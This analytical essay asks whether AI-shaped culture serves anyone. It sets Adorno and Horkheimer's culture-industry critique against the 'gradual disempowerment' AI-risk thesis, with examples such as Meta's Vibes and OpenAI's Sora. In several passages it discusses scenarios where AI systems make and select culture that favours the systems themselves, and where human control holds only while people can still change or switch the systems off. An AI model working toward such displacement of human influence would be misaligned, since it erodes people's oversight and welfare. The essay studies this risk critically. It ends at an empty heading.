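# Whether culture shaped by AI serves any human beneficiary

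## Two claims about whom culture serves

Songs, films, customs and beliefs change what people want and do, so social theorists have long asked whose interests culture serves. *The Culture Industry* (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944), a well-known work from the Frankfurt School, a circle of German social theorists that formed in the 1920s, held that commercial culture serves capital and those who rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of artificial intelligence, argues that culture could move away from the interests of all humans once AI systems make, spread and select most of it. That includes the people who own the systems, who would benefit under the first claim.

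### A feed of AI-made videos

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of exclusively AI-generated short videos in its Meta AI app. Meta said in its launch post, *Introducing Vibes* (2025), that the feed would become more personalised over time, which means that software picks different clips for each viewer. A person still types the prompt or chooses a clip to remix, but AI generates the video and software increasingly determines who sees it.

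Vibes gives viewers some amusement, and nobody forces them to watch, but watching is weak evidence that they are better off. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he had made himself "addicted" to TikTok to learn from it while his company built its own video app. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he deleted TikTok after scrolling for three hours one Saturday.

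Meta gets people's attention, and in some regions it can use their interactions with its AI products to personalise content and advertisements. It is harder to tell whether Meta gains on balance. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Vibes was still free in February 2026, and that Meta planned to test subscriptions but gave no usage figures. Meta did report that people generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. That comparison favours Vibes because, as Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* points out, the feed did not exist a year earlier.

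OpenAI's own venture, the Sora app, went worse. The company launched it on 30 September 2025 with the post *Sora 2 is here*, hoping to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the app had about 3.3 million downloads in November and 1.1 million in February, and $2.1 million in purchases over its whole life, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026 without giving an official reason, but Constantin attributes it to the computing capacity that Sora used. After about half a year of taking up viewers' time, the app was apparently not worth that capacity to OpenAI. The Information has since reported, in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive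 Sora*, that the company may bring it back.

Plenty of AI-made video remained elsewhere after Sora closed. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos as "AI slop", its term for obviously AI-generated visuals and low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices. The test used only one account and Kapwing's own definition of slop, but the result suggests that viewers can get an AI feed without seeking out a dedicated one.

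### Culture, variants and selection

The word "culture" first meant the way of life of a particular people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe how it expanded to include values, practices, norms, symbols and tools. Some scholars apply it to all collective human experience, while others think it is too vague to measure. The definition used here comes from Kulveit and colleagues and covers "beliefs, practices, values, and all forms of art and media". It includes lullabies, wedding customs, religious doctrines and video feeds such as Vibes.

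Adorno and Horkheimer wrote more narrowly about the "culture industry", meaning the film, radio, music and magazines that firms produce as standardised commodities. Their conclusions about it need not apply to culture as a whole, since bedtime songs could still serve children even if Hollywood serves its bankers.

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from the study of evolution to explain how culture changes. A cultural variant is one version of an idea, practice, story or style that competes with other versions to be copied. In a village of ten families, for example, five might sing a lullaby to one tune and five might sing the same words to another. Children learn a tune from any of these families and later sing it to their own children. If the first tune is easier to remember, more children will learn it, and after a few generations most of the village will sing it. This is cultural selection,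 the process by which some variants are copied more than others because of what they are like or what they do.

AI systems can take part in this process at any point. For example, Digiday's *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting* reports that YouTube has announced a tool that lets video-makers upload several versions of a video. An AI assistant then indicates which version would hold viewers the longest. The versions are variants, and a maker who publishes the predicted winner has let a machine do much of the selecting. The tool selects for watching time, regardless of whether viewers are glad afterwards.

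The definition of selection does not require that anyone benefit. A method for cooking a poisonous root safely spreads because the people who use it survive to teach it, whereas a false rumour spreads because it alarms people into repeating it.

### Random drift and movement in one direction

Luck also changes culture. Suppose that a village's ten families are split evenly between the two lullaby tunes, which are equally easy to remember. Each of ten families in the next generation then copies a family from the last one at random. The chance that the split stays at exactly five and five is 252 in 1,024, or about 25%. The other 75% of the time, the mix shifts only because of who happened to learn from whom. Over enough generations, one tune will vanish, and each is equally likely to be the survivor. Researchers who study evolution call this kind of chance change in copying random drift.

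Suppose instead that the first tune is catchier, so that a child who hears both equally often is one and a half times as likely to pick it up as the second. In a large village, its share would rise from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. In a small village, chance would still move its share up and down, but across a hundred such villages the catchier tune would win in most, whereas under random drift it would win in about half.

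Random drift also weakens as the number of learners grows. With ten families, a typical generation of pure luck shifts the share of a tune by about 16 percentage points; with a million families, by about a twentieth of one point. Chance alone will therefore not carry the culture of a large population far in a short time, unless many people copy from the same few sources. (A single AI model that millions of people consult could be such a source, in which case an accident of its training might travel a long way.)

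Writers on AI also use the word "drift" for cultural change that isn't random. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the rate of "maladaptive cultural drift" may increase, by which they mean hyper-engaging content, harmful ideologies and self-destructive practices that spread because they are good at spreading. Guilbeault and colleagues use "cultural drift" for populations slowly changing their outlook through repeated use of AI without recognising the source. Here, "drift" without the word "random" will mean a lasting movement of culture away from human interests.

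Selection by itself is not drift in that sense. If a tune wins because it soothes babies better, the village's culture has moved steadily in one direction and everyone there is better off. The gradual disempowerment claim is about selection by a criterion that is no longer tied to human welfare. Random drift can also do damage, especially to a complicated craft, which a community can lose by accident more easily than it can improve. But random drift gives no reason to expect culture to keep moving towards whatever suits AI systems.

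### The two claims

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote about the culture industry in a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The book circulated privately during the Second World War, and a printed edition appeared in Amsterdam in 1947, according to the catalogue entry for a later English translation, Horkheimer, Adorno and Jephcott (2002), *The Culture Industry*. They claim that film, radio and magazines form one uniform system, which its managers run as a business. They argue that the industry shapes consumers' needs and then cites those needs to justify its standard products, whereas its defenders say that consumers already had them. They also argue that technology owes its hold over society to the power of "those whose economic hold over society is greatest". On this account, culture serves the people who hold that economic power, while the public wrongly believes that it serves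 them.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the rival claim in January 2025, and a version of it appeared that July as a position paper, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. They argue that culture has suited people tolerably well so far, partly because people steer it on purpose and partly because every custom or story needed human hosts to survive. That dependence weakens if AI systems take over making, passing on and choosing culture. In the milder outcome they describe, human-oriented culture flourishes but becomes marginal, which they grant is "not obviously bad in and of itself". In the extreme outcome, culture operates mainly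 for and between AI systems, and people no longer benefit from it.

This is a forecast, and nobody has observed the extreme case. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but feels "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are. One objection it lists is that advanced AI might help people solve this problem if they avoid AI's other dangers.

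In both accounts, popularity does not prove that culture serves its audience. Adorno and Horkheimer treat the public's approval as part of the system, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a cultural variant can spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The accounts differ on whom culture serves instead. Discussing the economy, Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often concerns the concentration of power in a small group of people, and they ask readers to consider also that much of the power might pass to AI systems at the expense of humans.

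80,000 Hours sketches a sequence in which the leaders who adopt AI first benefit, their competitors follow, and signs that the systems no longer serve people appear only later. The owners' gains in 2026 could therefore be real but temporary. Neither platforms' current profits from AI-made culture nor the failure of a single app can settle whether the gradual disempowerment claim is true.

### Four possible answers

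The most familiar answer is that culture serves the public. On this view, people watch, sing and believe what does them some good, and makers who don't please them lose their audience. Meta gave this kind of answer when it explained its separate Vibes app by saying that users are "leaning into the format".

Culture may instead serve owners or rulers. Owners are the people who own or control the firms, platforms and AI systems that make and spread culture. Rulers are sometimes the same people, though they may want obedience more than revenue. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that today's most advanced models need capital, computing power and data that a few corporations and states hold, so the power to steer culture "sits with those who benefit from directing it".

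Culture might also serve institutions or AI systems by helping them persist. A company or ministry can keep growing even when its growth benefits no shareholder, employee or citizen, and stories that praise it help keep it going. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that selection by AI might favour cultural variants that AI systems can easily understand and transmit, or that benefit those systems more generally. How much this differs from serving nobody depends on whether institutions or AI systems can be better off.

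Culture may instead serve nobody. For example, a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain spreads because frightened people forward it. They lose time and peace of mind, its author gains nothing, and the letter itself has no welfare to increase.

The answer may differ between pop songs and political rumours, and may change over time for either. This matters because the remedies differ. If owners gain, a government can tax the gain or regulate the firm that makes it, and users or advertisers can press its managers to change what it promotes. Owners are able to make such changes. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to The Decoder's *Snap and LinkedIn are fighting back*, though it still allows videos that people edit with Snapchat's own AI tools, under a label.

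The pattern can continue even if nobody gains from it, and then there may be no profit worth taking away. Suppose that several platforms each add an AI-made feed because their viewers would otherwise leave for a rival that has one. Each platform gains by joining in, given what the others do, but all might be better off if none had begun. Persuading one manager to stop would then mostly send that platform's viewers to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that those who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A measure that binds all the platforms at once could help, such as a common rule, an enforceable agreement or a tax that changes what each gains by taking part.

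The politics would differ too. Owners who profit from a pattern have a reason to lobby against limits on it, while owners stuck in a race that harms them all have a reason to ask for limits that also bind their competitors. If AI systems sustain the pattern, limits work in either case only while people can still change those systems or switch them off.

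## Who benefits in the Frankfurt School's account

Adorno and Horkheimer developed their theory of the culture industry as German exiles in the United States. Kellner's *T.W. Adorno and the Dialectics of Mass Culture* reports that between 85 and 110 million Americans were buying cinema tickets each week at the time, and that many other exiles worked for the film industry in California, where the two men lived in the 1940s. Adorno and Horkheimer preferred the term "culture industry" to "mass culture" to resist the idea that this culture came from the masses.

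Horkheimer and Adorno's chapter "The Culture Industry" names many parties that gain from mass culture, including film studios, banks, makers of radio sets and "the system as a whole". A studio's ticket sales are easy to count, but it is much harder to show that a film helped "the system", and large profits wouldn't prove that it did.

### How the industry creates demand for its products

Adorno and Horkheimer begin by arguing that songs, films and magazine stories follow formulas so closely that a trained listener can guess the rest of a hit from its first notes, and a cinema-goer knows from the start whom the film will reward or punish. They also say that much of the variety serves to sort customers. A films and B films, or cheap and expensive magazines, differ mainly in budget and packaging, and they compare these differences to those between the cars of Chrysler and General Motors.

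Adorno used the term "pseudo-individuation" for the small touches that make a standard product seem unique. Andrae (1979), in *Adorno on film and mass culture*, gives a film star's hairstyle and a standardised jazz improvisation as examples. Such touches let customers feel they have chosen freely, even when they are choosing between versions of the same thing.

The industry's defenders said its products were alike because a few production centres had to supply millions of people, so identical goods had to meet identical needs in innumerable places. They said few people objected because the standards came from consumers' own needs. Adorno and Horkheimer reply that the result is a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need". A studio releases formula films, and people who have seen many of them learn how to follow them and what to expect. They buy tickets for more, and the studio then cites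 the sales as proof of what the public wanted all along.

Adorno and Horkheimer treat the sales as genuine. They point out that film companies reorganised shortly before the First World War by deliberately following the public's needs "as recorded at the box-office", and they say that obedience has not yet replaced demand. But they claim that the studios partly created the taste behind the sales.

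They support this with examples rather than measurements. Andrae recounts that Adorno came into conflict with his colleagues on the Princeton Radio Research Project because he refused to treat listeners' reactions as plain facts. He had a point, since a survey can show that listeners like swing, but not whether radio made them like it. For the same reason, the survey cannot be used to show that radio did. To find out, researchers would have to compare listeners who had heard different things, preferably including some whom the industry had not yet reached.

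Adorno and Horkheimer also deny that the technology itself requires uniformity. They contrast the telephone, which lets each subscriber speak, with the radio of their time, which made everyone listen to the same programmes with no way to reply. They attribute the difference to technology's function in the economy, and ultimately to the people with the most economic power. The comparison suggests that engineering alone did not determine how people would use radio, but it does not show who did or what they gained.

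### Profit, control and acceptance

The most obvious benefit is profit. Studios sell tickets, but American radio stations charged listeners nothing, so businesses profited from radio indirectly. Adorno and Horkheimer describe a radio concert conducted by Arturo Toscanini, which listeners heard free and without advertisements. Car and soap manufacturers paid to keep the stations running, and the electrical industry sold more radio sets.

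Adorno and Horkheimer argue that advertising also protects large firms from competitors. It is so expensive that only firms that already have money, or that banks and industrial capitalists choose to admit, can enter the market as sellers. The money large firms spend on advertising eventually flows back to them, so an advertisement could be worth its price to them even if it sold little of the product.

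Banks and heavy industry benefit differently, by gaining control over the media firms. Adorno and Horkheimer say the most powerful industries are steel, petroleum, electricity and chemicals, and call the culture monopolies "weak and dependent in comparison". Film companies depend on the banks, and the most powerful broadcasting company on the electrical industry. A media firm that failed to appease these interests would risk a purge.

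A bank's power to block a film is weaker evidence of benefit than it may seem. A comedy about greedy bankers can repay a loan as well as any other film, so the bank does not necessarily gain anything except interest from the films it lets through.

Adorno and Horkheimer's most ambitious claim is that the culture industry gives rulers a population that accepts the existing order. They write that "to be pleased means to say Yes." In their account, workers look for amusement to recover their strength for the next day, and get entertainment as automatic as the work they have just left. Donald Duck is beaten in the cartoons so that the audience can learn to take their own beatings. A typist who watches an unknown girl become a star sees that she has almost no chance herself, and is supposed to rejoice in the other girl's success. If this works, every employer and official benefits, including those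 who never invested in a film.

The audience benefits very little in this account. Adorno and Horkheimer grant that a housewife can sit unwatched in a dark cinema for a few hours, and that the unemployed can keep cool there in summer and warm in winter. But they think that if most cinemas and radio stations closed, consumers "would probably not lose so very much". This claim at least specifies a comparison, but they had no evidence from such a closure, and the millions who bought tickets every week might have disagreed. Adorno and Horkheimer could reply that the industry had taught these people to disagree, but they could give the same reply even if the audience were right.

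### Marcuse's false needs

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, extended the argument from entertainment to consumption in general. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) calls a need false if "particular social interests" impose it on a person to repress him. He says false needs perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice, and that they include most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest.

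Suppose a man works overtime for a year to replace a car that still runs, because advertisements have persuaded him that he needs a new one. The manufacturer gets a sale, his employer gets the extra hours, and he is delighted with the car. Marcuse would say that the man's delight does not make the need a true one. He calls this kind of satisfaction "euphoria in unhappiness", because it keeps people from noticing that society could now meet everyone's basic needs with much less work. In his view, only the needs for food, clothing and lodging have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. He would judge other needs by whether they help all individuals develop as fully as the available resources allow.

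Marcuse is vague about whose interests these are, writing of "vested interests", "external powers" and a "dominant interest" that demands repression. He is more concrete about industry, where he says managements have to get rid of excess capacity and so must create "the need for buying the goods that must be profitably sold". He also quotes the writer Stewart Meacham on planners at industrial firms who dream up new weapons and persuade the military that its future depends on buying them. According to *One-Dimensional Man*, the mass media have little difficulty presenting particular interests as those of "all sensible men". So the beneficiaries include manufacturers, arms contractors and the armed forces, and one could check what each gains.

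It is harder to check whether a need is false. Marcuse says that individuals must ultimately decide this for themselves, but that their answers are not their own until they are free. He also insists that no tribunal may decide for them, so nobody can tell the man with the new car that he is mistaken. Marcuse admits that how people who are not yet free could free themselves is a difficult question.

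Marcuse anticipates the objection that he overrates the media. He replies that people were conditioned long before mass-produced radio and television reached them. If a worker and his boss enjoy the same programme, he argues, this shows only how far workers have come to share the needs that preserve the Establishment. But the more that earlier conditioning explains, the less television adds, and the less the rulers would lose if television changed.

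### Rules that bind the owners too

The same tradition contains a different account, in which the people at the top have little choice either. It goes back to Karl Marx. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), he says that he deals with individuals only as personifications of economic categories, and he later describes the capitalist as capital personified. If a mill owner spends his profits on higher wages while his competitors spend theirs on faster machines, they can soon undercut him, and he eventually loses the mill. The owners who stay in business and get rich are those who reinvest, whatever their characters.

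Adorno and Horkheimer apply a similar thought to culture. They describe the logic of technology as "the coercive nature of society alienated from itself", which seems to mean that people experience their combined activity as an outside force that none of them chose. Managers in the culture industry appear to plan what audiences perceive, but society forces the plan on them, and commercial agencies give only "an artificial impression of being in command". This is hard to reconcile with the same chapter's remark that the "hidden subjective purposes" of company directors embody the direction society is moving in. They apparently wanted both a ruling group with purposes and a society that runs without anyone in charge.

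Adorno tried to reconcile these ideas in *Reflections on Class Theory*, written in 1942 and published after his death (Adorno, 2003). He argues that free competition is unjust among capitalists as well as towards workers. A firm's success depends on the capital and political connections it had before entering the market, so small owners surrender to large ones in return for protection and a share of the booty. "Capital" is therefore not a single beneficiary. To some degree, he says, both the owning class and the workers "are dominated by the system".

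But Adorno then takes much of this back. He writes that the ruling class also "rules through the system and ultimately dominates it", and that the system "always benefits the rulers, even when it seems to threaten them". As evidence that rulers act deliberately, he says they have used monopoly profits to raise workers' living standards, as a kind of handout that keeps the order stable. He also cites the meeting at the banker Kurt von Schroeder's house in January 1933, where Franz von Papen negotiated with Hitler. These examples support the claim that powerful people sometimes steer events to their own advantage, but not the claim that the system always benefits them. If even an apparent threat to the rulers counts as a benefit to them, it is hard to imagine an event that could prove the second claim wrong.

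By 1968 Adorno was less sure that anyone was in command. In an address to the German Society for Sociology, he said that administrators had joined the masses as objects of domination and had largely become functions of their own production apparatus (Adorno, 1968). He said the old oppression continued but had become anonymous, and he described relations of production "whose true beneficiaries one searches for in vain".

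That phrase comes closer than anything else in these texts to describing a society without a beneficiary, though it may only mean that the beneficiaries are hard to find. In the same sentence Adorno says that proletarians have become invisible. He had argued earlier in the address that a class can exist even if its members don't recognise it, because class depends on who controls the means of production. He presumably thought that the beneficiaries were hidden in the same way. He also said that production was still for profit, which somebody receives. In a similar passage quoted by Kellner, Adorno still assumes that powerful interests exist, but he tells critics to look less for the interest groups behind a piece of culture and more for the general tendencies "through which the most powerful interests realize themselves".

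Moishe Postone, a historian who later worked in this tradition, went further. He argued in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that domination in capitalism is, at the deepest level, the rule of abstract structures, which people create through their own labour, over everyone, rather than the rule of some people over others. Suppose that every weaver needs an hour to make a yard of cloth. One of them buys a loom that makes two yards an hour and, for a while, sells both at nearly the old price. Once all the weavers have the loom, the price of a yard falls by about half. Each must then weave twice as much to earn what she earned before, although nobody ordered this and no weaver can escape it alone.

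Postone denied that exploitation is the most basic feature of capitalism, not that it exists. The weaving example also shows that a process nobody controls can still benefit people, because anyone who buys cloth now pays half as much.

### Where this falls short of a culture that benefits nobody

People can benefit from a system they don't control. A film executive may have to make formula pictures or lose his job, and still enjoy the salary. The accounts of impersonal domination are therefore a clearer precedent for a culture that no one rules than for one that benefits no one.

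Marcuse, Adorno and Horkheimer anticipate part of the later argument. Marcuse describes a society that is "self-expanding and self-perpetuating", driven by growing needs that it generates. Adorno and Horkheimer say that anyone who resists the culture industry can survive only by fitting in. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect competitors to displace those who resist. In both cases, replacing a greedy owner with a kind one would change little.

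The Frankfurt School also assumed that the culture industry would continue to need people, both to make its products and to consume them. Writers, musicians and technicians made the songs and films, and audiences bought them or listened to advertisements. This put some limit on how bad the products could become for people, since a worker ruined by entertainment could neither do his job nor buy a ticket. The limit still allowed plenty of boredom and obedience.

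The school did consider machines taking over much of the work. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that technology had "in principle made the masses redundant as producers", and that men in top posts maintained the economy to keep their own positions. They thought these men would go on providing for the masses, or at least for those who conformed. On this view the rulers still need a public, though not all of its labour.

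Marcuse was more hopeful about automation. He quoted a passage from Marx's notebooks in which the worker steps out of the production process and becomes its supervisor. Marcuse argued that automation taken to its technical limits seemed incompatible with a society based on exploiting human labour, and that fully automating necessary work would give people free time in which they could live for themselves. Yet he observed that as human labour makes up a smaller part of production, the opposition loses political power, which is very close to one of the worries behind gradual disempowerment. However, he was thinking of organised workers and their unions, and of machines that made goods for people, and he did not discuss machines that might also choose the songs or replace the audience.

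### The missing link between benefit and cause

The main criticism of the benefit claim is that, even if mass culture makes workers docile and docile workers benefit the owners of industry, it does not follow that mass culture exists or continues because of this benefit. A theorist who claims this must explain how the benefit leads the people who make culture to make more of the same. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this objection to Marxist explanations in general in the 1980s.

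The culture industry chapter does explain how profit shapes which films get made. Films that sell pay for similar films, while a studio whose films don't sell has to change them or close. Banks could exert control in much the same way, because a bank that dislikes a studio's films can refuse the next loan.

Owners as a class might want films that encourage acceptance, but each studio would rather that another studio made them, because its own shareholders receive little of the benefit. Suppose that an obedient workforce is worth $100 million a year to all the country's owners together, and that one studio's shareholders own 1% of its businesses. A film that made the workforce 1% more valuable would bring the owners $1 million, of which the studio's shareholders would get $10,000. If a rebellious film would earn the studio $500,000 more at the box office, its shareholders would be better off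 with the rebellious film.

Adorno and Horkheimer attribute decisions to a system without identifying the people who made them. When a firm loses money because it cannot fully exploit its contract with a declining star, they call the loss "a legitimate expense for the system as a whole". They don't say who decided that the expense was legitimate, or who would repay the firm. Adorno's 1942 essay likewise attributes workers' rising living standards to "the system's consciousness" of what it needs to survive. A system has no consciousness, so particular people must have judged what it needed and had some reason to act on that judgment.

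Coordination among owners is one way to fill the gap, and Adorno and Horkheimer mention an "agreement – or at least the determination" among executives to produce nothing that departs from their own rules. An agreement would fill the gap if somebody enforced it. Hollywood had such an enforcer in the Hays Office, which vetted scripts and films for the studios, although much of its work concerned sex and crime rather than labour relations. A shared determination would do much less to fill the gap, since executives who all fear untried scripts will make similar films without any thought for the social order.

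Obedience might also be a by-product. Formula films may sell because they are easy to follow, and happen to leave their viewers passive. The owners of industry would then benefit, but their benefit would not explain why the films are made, because studios would keep making them even if the films made viewers more likely to strike.

Mass culture's effect on audiences is uncertain. Andrae, who is sympathetic to much of the theory, criticises Adorno for treating the commercial music of white swing bands as if it were all of jazz. He argues that Black Americans consciously used jazz to rebel against white values and assert their own identity. The same kind of music could apparently encourage conformity in one audience and defiance in another. Adorno and Horkheimer end the chapter by saying that consumers feel compelled to buy the industry's products "even though they see through them". In the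 1942 essay, Adorno says that people do not need to be influenced, because mass culture only makes them "yet again what they already are". If work and the fear of losing it have already made people obedient, owners would gain little from songs that encourage obedience.

This criticism weakens the claim about obedience more than the claim about a circle of manipulation and retroactive need. Audiences come to like what they have often seen, and producers make more of what has sold. This can continue as long as producers cover their costs, even if nobody becomes more obedient, audiences are no better off, and no ruling class benefits.

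## What it means for a culture to serve someone

People who say that mass culture serves capital may mean that it makes the owners of industry better off, and may also mean that it persists because it does so. A hot summer makes ice-cream sellers better off, but that benefit doesn't cause the hot weather. A safe way to cook a poisonous root, however, has lasted partly because it kept the cooks alive.

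Here, "benefits" means only that a culture leaves people better off than a stated alternative would. The claim that the culture persists because of this benefit is a functional explanation, which needs more evidence.

*How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of function. A thing's "role function" is what it does in a particular setting, as when somebody tightens a screw with a knife. A thing has a "proper function" only if it is there because of what it does, as knives are there because they cut. If a film happens to calm factory workers, calming them is only its role function.

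A practice can also outlast the benefit that explains it. Suppose a village began to fast every spring because its grain ran low, and neighbouring villages that didn't fast starved. The villagers' descendants may still fast, even though they now shop at a supermarket. The past benefit helps explain why they fast, but the fast need not benefit anyone today.

### Cohen and Elster on functional explanation

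The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that Marx's theory relies on functional explanations. On his reading, societies have the forms of ownership they do because those forms help tools, skills and knowledge develop. Cohen agreed that an effect cannot produce its own cause, so he based the explanation on a fact that holds before the effect occurs. Before anyone sets up a factory system, it may already be true that such a system would raise output, and that fact could help explain why people end up with one.

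Cohen thought that such an explanation could be correct even if nobody knew how it worked. Williams (2004) quotes his giraffe example in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of seminar notes on the dispute. One can correctly say that giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, without saying how that benefit led to longer necks. For evidence, Cohen proposed looking at parallel cases. For culture, this might mean checking whether calming films appeared where owners had restless workers and were missing where they didn't.

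Such comparisons can mislead. One student in the seminar recalled a cereal advertisement that cited a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. Social class turned out to be involved. The teacher replied that even if breakfast did improve schoolwork, that would not explain why children eat it. That explanation would require evidence that doing well at school leads children to eat breakfast more often.

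Jon Elster demanded a link of this kind. He accepted a functional explanation only if it met five conditions, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote. For formula films and the owners of industry, the conditions would be:

1. The films make workers docile.
2. Docile workers benefit the owners.
3. The film-makers do not intend this effect.
4. The owners do not recognise that the films cause it.
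5. The effect leads to more such films, by a causal feedback loop that passes through the owners.

There is little evidence for the first condition. The second is plausible, because strikes cost money. The fifth is the most problematic. If docile workers make a soap manufacturer richer and he spends some of the extra money on radio advertising, he will choose the programmes that sell soap, whether or not they keep his workers docile.

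A suitable loop is easier to imagine in a company town where one family owns both the mill and the only cinema. If rousing films lead to strikes that ruin the mill, the cinema closes too. After a few decades, most of the surviving cinemas in such towns will be those that showed calming films, even if no owner noticed the connection. Adorno and Horkheimer describe no such loop for Hollywood, where thousands of owners would share the gain from docile workers and few of them chose the films.

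Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think Elster made an "enormous mistake" in requiring the benefit to be unintended and unrecognised. They argue that someone notices almost every recurring effect, and that hidden benefits are especially hard to test for. Without those two conditions, the explanation could also cover a mill owner who notices that musicals bring quiet weeks and therefore books more of them. Elster would call that an intentional explanation. Either way, it needs evidence about how owners choose films.

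In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster (1984) also objects to how Marxists defend such claims against contrary evidence. When the state acts against capitalists' short-term interests, they say it is protecting their long-term ones. Elster replies that a feedback process cannot sustain a practice through benefits that have not yet arrived. A studio that loses money on soothing films will close before a more peaceful generation of workers grows up to repay the owners. Only people who plan ahead can accept a loss now for a later gain, so anyone who makes this argument needs evidence of a plan.

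The phrase "capitalist interest" allows a similar evasion. According to the seminar notes, Elster distinguished the profits of a single capitalist, the interest of the capitalist class, and the interest of capital itself in appearing legitimate. A writer who switches between these meanings can claim that almost any policy serves capitalist interest.

*Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books reports that Cohen came to agree with Elster that functional explanations of social change are indefensible. That conclusion is stronger than necessary, since Elster himself accepted that competition can select firms with profitable habits, whatever their managers' reasons for adopting them. Elster's demand for a feedback loop, through which a culture's effects help sustain it, seems right, but only for claims about why a culture persists, since we can show that a culture makes someone richer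 without finding such a loop.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread in the past because they helped the communities that used them flourish, while practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it. If AI weakens this feedback loop, as they fear, people might still enjoy much of the resulting culture, but their enjoyment would no longer help explain why it lasted.

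### Wants, feelings and real interests

Suppose Marta spends two hours every night watching a serial that an AI system writes for her. Each episode ends at a point that makes her want the next one. Whether the serial benefits her depends partly on what it means to be better off.

One answer is that Marta is better off if she gets what she wants. Kulveit and colleagues start from this standard, since they define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. Outsiders can apply it without judging her life, using her choices as evidence of what she wants. But Marta may want another episode at midnight and wish at breakfast that she had slept. Her viewing hours reflect only what she wanted at midnight.

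Another answer depends on how her life feels to her. Researchers could ask her at random moments how she feels, and might find that the serial bores her for much of the evening. But people can feel good in a bad situation. In the worst economic outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people struggle to meet basic needs but may have plenty of engaging virtual worlds and drugs that induce pleasant moods, so some of them might report feeling fine.

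Some theorists appeal instead to "real" interests, meaning roughly what people would want if they were in a better position to decide. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the powerful can shape what other people want, so that no open conflict arises. To say that this harms people, one has to say what they would otherwise have wanted, which Lukes took to be what they would choose if they were relatively free of that power. He looked for evidence in times when control loosened or people had a chance to escape it. For example, some lower-caste Indians converted to religions that rejected caste when they could, which suggests that they had not simply accepted their rank.

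The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguished what people would want with perfect knowledge from what they would want if they had formed their wants in good conditions, without coercion or severe deprivation. He also discussed how critical theorists test a belief by asking whether the people who hold it would give it up if they learned how they had come to hold it.

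One could try something similar on Marta. Suppose she learns that the AI system compared forty endings to find the one most likely to keep her out of bed. If she is disgusted and stops watching, that is some evidence that the serial was against her real interests. If she shrugs and plays the next episode, a critic can still say that she hasn't understood, but it is unclear what she could do to prove the critic wrong. A claim about someone's real interests is useful mainly when the person making it says in advance what would count against it.

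### Judging a culture by the tastes it formed

Culture helps shape what people want, what they enjoy and what they would choose on reflection. Kulveit and colleagues concede this in a footnote, citing the modern Western idea that individuality and freedom are central to a meaningful life, which many past cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. They maintain that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare, but the footnote gives no measure of welfare. Their definition of alignment doesn't provide one either. If AI-made serials taught everyone to want AI-made serials, culture would count as well aligned because it satisfied what humans wanted.

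Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering, but do not feel a change in their own wants as a loss. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean a process in which AI agents gradually displace the ways communities produce, choose, pass on and contest culture. By the end of this process, culture no longer primarily serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people cannot recognise the displacement.

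The definition includes people's failure to notice, so their contentment can never count as evidence against a claim that AI has captured them. Sahoo also overstates how completely such changes go unnoticed. Many people complain about feeds they use every day, and Sam Altman noticed enough to delete TikTok.

Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies with binding authority over the use of AI in culture. They would set rules for each class of AI product before companies released it, so that members could judge it before it shaped their tastes. Sahoo admits that an assembly might legitimately choose more AI culture, and says that governments should respect that choice while keeping the ability to change it later. Judging products before release avoids one bias but introduces another, against the unfamiliar, since people often dislike new kinds of music that their grandchildren love.

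It would be safer to ask both people who grew up before a change and people who grew up after it. If both groups say it made life worse, neither group's upbringing can easily explain the agreement. Some harms depend very little on taste. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that morality varies with circumstances but is minimally anchored in the avoidance of suffering, because pain, injury, deprivation and death have a biological basis that all humans share. A culture that left people hungry would harm them whatever it had taught them to like, but most disputes about films and feeds concern subtler harms.

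### Whether humanity has an interest at all

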